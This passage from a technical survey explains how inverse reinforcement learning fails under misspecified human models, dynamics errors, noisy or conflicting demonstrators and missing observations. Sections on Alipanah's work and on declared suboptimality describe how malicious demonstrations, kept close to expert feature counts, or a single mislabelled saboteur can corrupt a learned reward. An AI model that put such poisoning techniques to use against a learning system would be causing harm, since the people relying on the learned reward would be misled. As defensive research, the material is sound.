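When the algorithm assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with some other bias, however, the resulting losses were much larger than the differences between the biases themselves, and sometimes the inference was worse than ignoring the behaviour. In a small gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann model has no such horizon, so the algorithm concludes that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

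These errors are consistent with the stability theorem, which allows large errors when the divergence is large, as it can be when biases are strong. Chan and colleagues also found that an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even modelling short-sightedness in the wrong way (as a fixed planning horizon instead of heavy discounting, or the reverse) worked better than assuming there was none. A roughly correct model therefore seems worth having, as Hong and colleagues also concluded.

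### Errors in the discount rate and the dynamics

Skalse and Abate reach a much more negative conclusion about the same two kinds of misspecification. They prove that, for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, optimality, Boltzmann and MCE models are not $\varepsilon$-robust to any error in the discount rate, however small, as long as actions affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition function, even one that affects only a single action in a single state.

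They explain the result with an environment of three states. From $s_0$, the agent can go straight to $s_2$ or make a detour through $s_1$. Suppose the direct step earns 1, and the two steps of the detour have one of these pairs of rewards:

| True reward | First detour step | Second detour step | Detour's value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Detour's value at $\gamma = 0.89$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |
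| B | −900 | 1,000 | 0 | −10 |

A demonstrator who discounts at 0.9 values the detour at 0 under both rewards, and so behaves identically. An algorithm that assumes 0.89 must therefore infer the same reward in both cases, and that reward makes the direct route better. At 0.89, the direct route is better under B, but under A the detour is worth 9 more. Since the only choice is at $s_0$, the STARC distance between the inferred reward and A is 1.

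In general, two rewards that are almost a distance of 1 apart can produce the same behaviour, so the inferred reward must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them. This can still happen when the error in the discount rate is smaller, but the rewards have to be larger. For instance, if the rates are 0.9 and 0.899, multiplying the detour rewards by ten has the same effect.

The same problem can arise even when the true reward has no large values that almost cancel, such as 900 and −1,000. An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.89 can subtract 890 from the first detour step and add 1,000 to the second without changing the behaviour it predicts. If it returns this reward, evaluating it at the demonstrator's rate of 0.9 adds 10 to the detour's value and makes the detour look better than the direct route.

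Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems. For instance, if every reward in the example must be between −1 and 1, the same potential shaping can change the detour's value by at most 0.02, which matters only if the two routes are almost equally good. Such changes can add up to more in longer tasks.

Errors in the dynamics work in a similar way, through S'-redistribution. Suppose a grid's floor is so slippery that an agent trying to move right goes right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these movements, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the opposite amounts for leftward movements and nothing for vertical ones. The two rewards are equivalent on the slippery floor, where trying to move right earns 1 on average under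 either. On a dry floor, where every move succeeds, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. An algorithm that wrongly models the demonstrator's floor as dry can't determine which reward is true.

### Deviations that do little harm

Some misspecification is completely harmless by Skalse and Abate's measure. They proved in earlier work that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in $\beta$, and the MCE model to any error in the weight $\alpha$. If the demonstrator is noisier than the algorithm assumes, the inferred rewards all shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Hong and colleagues' measure counts this as an error because the parameters change.

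Skalse and Abate also show that, for these two models, the error stays below $\varepsilon$ if and only if the demonstrator always acts as the model predicts for some reward within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For example, if the expert in charge of the falling robot acts as if the penalty for a fall were 200 instead of 100, the algorithm infers 200, and the STARC distance from the true reward is only 0.02. The expert who slips once in 1,000 decisions acts as if a fall earned a small reward, so the distance is 0.59.

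This helps to explain why the optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues fix the form of the reward and leave a few parameters open, only one in their experiments. An algorithm that can vary only the reward for reaching the goal can't add 1,000 to one step and subtract 890 from another. Strong log-concavity also excludes any parameter whose value doesn't affect the predicted behaviour. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and look for the worst case, and their proofs rely on changes to the reward that leave the predicted behaviour the same.

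The two theorems also use different distances, one between parameters and the other between policy orderings. Neither theorem reliably predicts the error when the reward is a neural network. The network has far too many parameters for a unique best fit, but its training makes some of the rewards in the worst-case proofs much less likely than others.

### Imitating an expert who faces different dynamics

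If the aim is only to imitate the expert, an error in the dynamics does limited damage. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner whose environment differs from the expert's, like a self-driving car that learns from recordings of another model of car. Their MCE learner matches how often the expert visits each state. They proved that the mismatch changes its true return by at most

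$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d$$

where $d$ is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. Unlike Skalse and Abate's result, this limit shrinks to zero with the mismatch, because it concerns the return of one policy and not the ranking of all of them.

In one example, a good state gives a reward of 1 at every step and a bad state gives −1. The expert always tries to reach the good state, but in its environment 5% of attempts end in the bad one. In the learner's environment every attempt succeeds, so to match the expert's visits the learner goes to the bad state on purpose 5% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is 8.1 instead of 9, a loss of 0.9, although the general formula would allow a loss of 9.

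Viano and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability at each step and makes the worst possible move. If that probability is 5% in the example, the opponent's moves account for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the learner's own policy always heads for the good one and the loss disappears.

They tested the method in several grid environments, with up to 20% random movement for the expert and 10% for the learner. The standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method's return stayed close to the ideal. The robust method was sometimes slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise, because it guarded against interference that didn't occur. The designer has to choose the opponent's strength. If it is too low, the losses again grow with the mismatch, and if it is too high, the learner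 becomes overcautious.

### Scoring rewards by the expert's shortfall

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly accepted that behaviour cannot single out one reward, and have looked for guarantees that hold anyway. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) start with the feasible set, which contains all rewards that make the expert optimal. This set can change drastically when the expert deviates in a single state.

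Suppose a task consists of one decision, made in one of 100 equally likely states. In every state, the reward is $\theta$ for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert always takes the first action, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one of the 100 states, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible, which makes the expert indifferent between the two actions in every state.

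Lazzati and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a score, the expert's shortfall under a candidate reward $r$:

$$\bar{C}(r) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E)$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return under $r$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. A deviation in one state out of 100 raises the shortfall of $\theta = 1$ from 0 to only 0.01, so the reward remains a good explanation. In a version for experts known to be suboptimal, the designer specifies a range for the expert's true shortfall, and the score measures how far the candidate reward's shortfall lies outside it.

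Some small deviations change the score a lot. The change equals the return that the deviation loses under the candidate reward, so the performance difference identity applies here too. In the 100-step corridor where a mistake ends all reward, one wrong action on the first step raises the true reward's shortfall from 0 to 100.

A low shortfall is also weak evidence that a reward is correct. Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a shortfall of 0.01, and so does the reward that swaps the values of the cake and the soup. A reward of zero for everything has no shortfall.

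### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

If many rewards fit the data, it might be safer to choose a course of action that does tolerably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss for each use of the learned reward and pick the answer whose largest loss across these rewards is smallest. They call this worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

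The owner of the five-cell corridor could use this method to decide whether to build the shortcut, which carries a 10% risk of falling. The recordings fit both a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 100. If the owner builds the shortcut and the penalty is really 100, the robot loses 7.56 compared with the safe route. If the owner keeps the safe route and the penalty is really 1, the robot loses 2.34 compared with the shortcut. The safe route has the smaller worst-case loss, and the owner knows its size. Most IRL algorithms would instead pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one.

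This protection depends on the true reward being in the feasible set, and an expert's occasional mistakes may exclude it. Lazzati and Metelli allow for feasible sets that include every reward under which the expert falls short of optimal by at most $t$. A larger $t$ allows for more mistakes but also admits more wrong rewards, so the worst-case loss rises.

In min-max IRL, one player looks for a reward that makes the expert look better than the learner, and the other improves the learner's policy. For rewards that are linear in known features, the squared parameter error, weighted by how strongly each parameter affects behaviour, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. Similar guarantees apply under misspecification, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one. If the expert has a bad habit, more trajectories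 make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error the habit causes.

### Choosing more informative environments

Demonstrations from different environments can help even when more from the same environment would not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

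The method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that should reveal most about the parameters that are still uncertain, as measured by the curvature of the optimal value function. This curvature plays much the same role as $c$ in the stability theorem. Where it is zero, no amount of data from that environment will reveal the parameter.

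If the expert fits the assumed model, the return lost by using the learned reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward.

The shortcut example shows how much the choice of environment can affect the error in the inferred reward. Suppose the owner lets the expert choose between the shortcut and the safe route, and the algorithm assumes a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. The expert would take the shortcut 91% of the time with a penalty of 1, and about once in 2,000 decisions with a penalty of 100, so a few recordings are enough to distinguish the two penalties. If the expert also takes the shortcut by mistake once in 100 decisions, the algorithm infers a penalty of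 about 70 instead of 100, which still ranks a fall far below staying put. When the expert chose directly between the door, staying put and a fall, the same rate of mistakes led to an inferred reward of 5.4 for falling.

This only works if the algorithm has the correct risk for the shortcut. The active method also needs the dynamics of every environment it can choose, the features that make up the reward, and the expert's noise level. An error in the risk would cause an error in the inferred penalty. If the true risk is 10% but the algorithm uses 5%, it has to roughly double the penalty to explain why the expert avoids the shortcut.

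## Demonstration sets in which a minority of trajectories deviate

When only a minority of the trajectories deviate, the others limit the error in the inferred reward. How much they limit it depends on how the algorithm combines the trajectories; maximum-entropy IRL, for example, averages them.

### Averaging feature counts

Because maximum-entropy IRL matches expected feature counts, its target is the average count over the whole data set, whoever supplied each trajectory. Suppose a robot chooses once between a door and a charging point, and the only feature is 1 if it goes through the door and 0 if it doesn't. If 90% of the trajectories have a count of 1 and 10% have a count of 0, the target is

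$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

With a weight $w$ on this feature, the maximum-entropy policy takes the door with probability $e^w/(e^w+1)$. This equals 0.9 when $w = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. Other shares of deviating trajectories give other weights:

| Share going to the charging point | Target feature count | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | grows without limit |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 |
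| 10% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that follows the noisy policy goes to the charging point 10% of the time, as would a policy cloned from the same data. A learner that maximises the inferred reward always takes the door until the deviating trajectories become a majority.

The inferred reward can still be badly wrong, as it was for the expert who occasionally slipped. If the deviating 10% end in a fall instead, the same calculation gives falling a reward of $10 - \log 9 = 7.8$, far above the 0 for staying put.

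Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, works out what averaging does to the true return. Let $\delta$ be the share of deviating trajectories, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\pi_A$ the policy behind the deviating trajectories. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and the learned policy matches the average counts exactly, then

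$$J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) = (1-\delta)\,J(\pi_E) + \delta\,J(\pi_A)$$

The loss is $\delta$ times the difference in return between the two policies. A small minority can therefore cause a large loss only if its return is far below the expert's. If the deviating trajectories resemble the expert's, so that the feature counts of the two policies are at most a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ apart, the loss is at most $\delta\varepsilon$ times the length of the true weight vector.

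### Malicious and random trajectories in two gridworlds

Alipanah tested inverse reinforcement learning in two gridworlds, with an adversary contributing some of the demonstrations. CliffWorld is a small grid in which the robot has to walk around a cliff to reach a goal. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 in each cliff cell and −1 per step. Four Rooms is a larger grid with narrow passages between the rooms. Its rewards are +1 at the goal, −3 in a hazardous cell and −1 per step. Runs last 10 steps in CliffWorld and 50 in Four Rooms.

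Each data set contained 1,000 demonstrations, of which between 0 and 100% were malicious trajectories. These had a low true return, but their average feature counts had to stay within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. For comparison, other data sets contained random trajectories under the same limit. Alipanah used maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward from each data set, trained a new policy on that reward and measured the policy's true return. The results are averages over 30 repetitions in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

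In CliffWorld, a 10% share of malicious trajectories reduced the return about as much as a 50% share of random ones. Alipanah and Pant (2025), in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, report that this loss was about 10 units, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. In a related paper, they report that altering 10% of the demonstrations did up to three times as much harm as adding 10% random trajectories.

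If losses are proportional to the share of deviating trajectories, the first comparison implies that a malicious trajectory is five times as harmful as a random one, not three times. The ratio probably depends on the similarity limit, because as Alipanah relaxed the limit, the harm from random trajectories levelled off while the harm from malicious ones kept growing.

The averaging formula also implies that a malicious run would have to earn about 100 less than an expert's run for a tenth of the data to cause the loss of 10 units. That is possible in CliffWorld because a fall doesn't end the run, so the robot can incur the penalty again at every step. Average returns did drop to about −80 at the largest shares and loosest limits. If a fall ended the run, a single trajectory could do much less damage.

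The formula is only a guide here, because the new policies maximised the inferred reward and did not have to match the average counts. Even so, the return fell almost linearly as the share or the limit increased, as the formula predicts.

The harm was small when the malicious trajectories had to stay close to the expert's feature counts, even if they made up much of the data. It was also smaller in Four Rooms, where returns dropped little except at the largest shares of malicious trajectories and the loosest limits. Alipanah attributes this to the larger state space, the milder penalty, and the longer runs, which leave time to recover. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show which mattered. A given value of $\varepsilon$ is also a stricter limit in Four Rooms, because feature counts add up over five times as many steps.

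The adversary in these tests knew the environment, the true reward and the expert's demonstrations. Alipanah describes this as a worst case, and an adversary with less information would probably do less harm. But bad data may be hardest to filter out where filtering matters most. Alipanah trained a neural network without labels to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers, then checked whether the two kinds of trajectory formed separate groups. The groups were clearly separate in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld.

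### Three kinds of noise

In a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) obtained more reassuring results with accidental errors. The task was to cross a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the other. Each test used 200 trajectories and ran 100 times. The algorithm had no information about which trajectories contained errors, unlike D-REX, which adds noise on purpose and treats the noisier runs as worse.

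Perdikis compared three kinds of noise. In the first, the expert takes a random action with some probability at every step. In the second, the expert has a random bias, a fixed distortion of the policy that affects all 200 trajectories in the same way. In the third, most experts act optimally, but some trajectories contain wrong actions in about half their steps. Only the third is contamination in the sense used here, since the other two affect every trajectory.

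| Noise | Highest level tested | Failures to reach the goal | Largest change in the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% of steps | none below 70%, 2 in 100 runs at 70%, 17 at 80% | about 120% |
| Shared bias | 40% of action probabilities | some even at 5%, more from 15% | about 35% |
| Anomalous trajectories | 80% of trajectories | none | just over 60% |

The last column compares the inferred reward, cell by cell, with the reward inferred from clean demonstrations. Shared bias changed the reward least but was the only noise that caused failures at low levels. Judging noise by the total difference in reward would therefore have ranked shared bias, the most harmful type, as the mildest.

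A plausible reason is that random errors spread over the whole grid, while a shared bias makes every expert linger in the same few cells. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the extra visits by giving those cells a higher reward, and a policy that maximises the reward may stay there instead of going to the goal. Perdikis did not test this explanation.

Learning may have tolerated 80% anomalous trajectories because their error rate never reached the harmful level. Only about half of the actions in these trajectories were wrong. The first kind of noise began to cause failures when actions were random at 70% of steps, which makes slightly more of them wrong, about 52%, if each cell has one best action.

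Other features of the test made success easier. Trajectories could run for up to 25,000 steps, so even the anomalous ones should normally have ended at the goal, and the data contained no evidence that the goal was unattractive. The grid had no negative rewards, and a policy passed if it reached the goal at all. In CliffWorld, the malicious trajectories could spend their whole length on the cliff, and every penalty counted towards the result. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though both used maximum-entropy IRL on small grids.

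### Demonstrators with opposite or conflicting goals

Another Delft thesis, *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Koev, 2024), tested AIRL using some demonstrations from malicious agents trained on the true reward with its sign reversed. The tasks were Lunar Lander, a version of it that also penalises engine use, and a grid in which an agent collects gold and a gem while avoiding dragons. In all three, AIRL did about as well with 10% malicious demonstrations as with none, but failed to learn the task with 25% or 50%.

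This suggests a threshold, whereas Alipanah found a steady decline. Koev trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected the results. Koev's malicious demonstrators also had no similarity limit, and the two studies used different tasks and algorithms. This evidence is not enough to conclude that AIRL resists contamination better than maximum-entropy IRL.

Koev also mixed demonstrators with different but legitimate goals. In the grid, one group collected only the gold and the other only the gem. Trained on equal numbers of both, AIRL gave the gold a positive reward and the gem a negative one, so it dropped one goal instead of averaging the two. The new agent had a true return of 1.0, compared with 1.8 for an agent whose demonstrators collected both items. In the lander task, Koev concluded that AIRL did average the goals, but the evidence is weak because engine use did not change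 steadily with the mix of demonstrations.

*Conflicting demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Labbé, 2023) found that severe conflict between demonstrations made it harder to recover the rewards with maximum-entropy IRL. An easily reached goal could crowd out a harder one. Whether the conflicting trajectories came from one agent or two seemed to make no difference, as expected from an algorithm that uses only the average of the demonstrations.

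### Declaring how suboptimal each demonstrator is

If the data identify who supplied each trajectory, an algorithm can treat good and bad demonstrators differently. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend maximum-entropy IRL with a general model of how demonstrators fall short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead start from a declared level of suboptimality for each one. If demonstrator $k$ follows policy $\pi_k$ and has a declared level $\epsilon_k$, a candidate reward $r$ has to satisfy

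$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

The left-hand side is the shortfall that Lazzati and colleagues use to score rewards. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the algorithm keeps those that nobody rules out. Kim and colleagues also fix the overall scale of the rewards, because otherwise the levels would have no meaning.

Suppose going through the door is worth 5 more than going to the charging point. Nine demonstrators choose the door and have a declared level of 0, so the door must be worth at least as much as the charging point. The tenth chooses the charging point and has a declared level of 5, so the door can be worth at most 5 more. In the rewards that satisfy both constraints, the difference ranges from 0 to 5, which includes the true value.

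The range doesn't depend on how many demonstrators make each choice. It would be the same if nine demonstrators with a level of 5 went to the charging point and one with a level of 0 used the door, whereas maximum-entropy IRL would infer that the charging point is better.

This also makes the method vulnerable to a single wrong label. If the tenth demonstrator has a declared level of 0, the method leaves only the possibility that the door and the charging point are worth the same. With the same trajectory, averaging would still produce a clear preference for the door, with a weight of 2.2. A saboteur who passes for an expert could therefore do more harm to this method than to averaging, which it is meant to improve on.

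Kim and colleagues' theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the declared levels never rule out a reward in the set they want to recover. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the set of candidates. They prove two bounds on how suboptimal the truly best policy can look under any remaining reward. One applies if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy and the demonstrators' declared levels are low.

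The other requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared level rules it out and is close to that demonstrator's actual shortfall under some correct reward. No demonstrator has to be near-optimal. The declared level must be close to the actual shortfall because a level that is too low rules out correct rewards, while one that is too high rules out very few rewards at all.

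Many rewards usually remain possible, including one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a policy known to be poor, such as random behaviour.

One experiment compared a new method with a maximum-entropy method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route. Error was measured by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The maximum-entropy method's error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the average demonstrator ignored most portals however many demonstrators there were. In an easier test, where each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the error fell from 0.428 to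 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

A constant reward would have an error of 0 by this measure, so a low error does not prove that the reward is informative. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. They measured how often the trained model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one, a test on which a constant reward would score 0.5. The score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than a constant reward.

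Neither experiment tested a few bad trajectories among many good ones. In the harder grid test and the arithmetic task, every demonstrator was seriously flawed. In the easier grid test, the demonstrators ranged from one who knew a single portal to one who knew all 20. Every demonstrator in the grid had the same declared level of 0.1, so the improvement did not come from knowing who was better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance, but this requires an independent way to measure performance.

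### Treating deviations as missing information

A minority of trajectories may also deviate for a good reason that the data set doesn't contain. In a medical example from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), doctors prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

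Benac and colleagues assume that the experts are near-optimal and look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make their actions look optimal. Because they cannot reconstruct the missing observations, they adjust the reward instead. The algorithm first infers one reward for all trajectories in the usual way and freezes it. It then adjusts the reward separately for each trajectory in certain regions of the recorded states, keeping the adjustments as small as it can while matching the expert's actions. The average total size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

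They tested this on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. In each case they hid some information from the algorithm:

| Task and available information | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
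| Navigation, one hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

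The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden facts matter. Elsewhere, ordinary IRL matched almost every action. The adjustments were about the same size whether one hidden fact governed one decision or two, but more than twice as large with two independent hidden facts. In intensive care, adding variables that barely help predict the doctors' choices hardly changed the size of the adjustments, while adding the useful ones more than halved it. The size therefore seems to depend on how much decision-relevant information is missing, not on the number of missing variables.

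The high match rates are weaker evidence than they look because the algorithm fits each trajectory's adjustments to the actions in that same trajectory. A 90% match therefore doesn't measure how well the method predicts what a doctor will do next. With large enough adjustments, the method could fit any sequence of actions. The sizes of the adjustments can be compared only under the same settings, because changing the model's noise level changes their scale. Benac and colleagues add that the method may be difficult to use when each state has many variables.

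Benac and colleagues' method relies mainly on the assumption that the experts are near-optimal, whereas Kim and colleagues' method allows for demonstrators who are far from optimal. If one robot in ten goes to the charging point, Benac and colleagues' method adjusts for a hidden reason, such as a low battery. It would make the same kind of adjustment if the robot had a fault or a saboteur had supplied the recording, so someone has to rule out those explanations by other means before treating the size of the adjustment as a measure of missing information.
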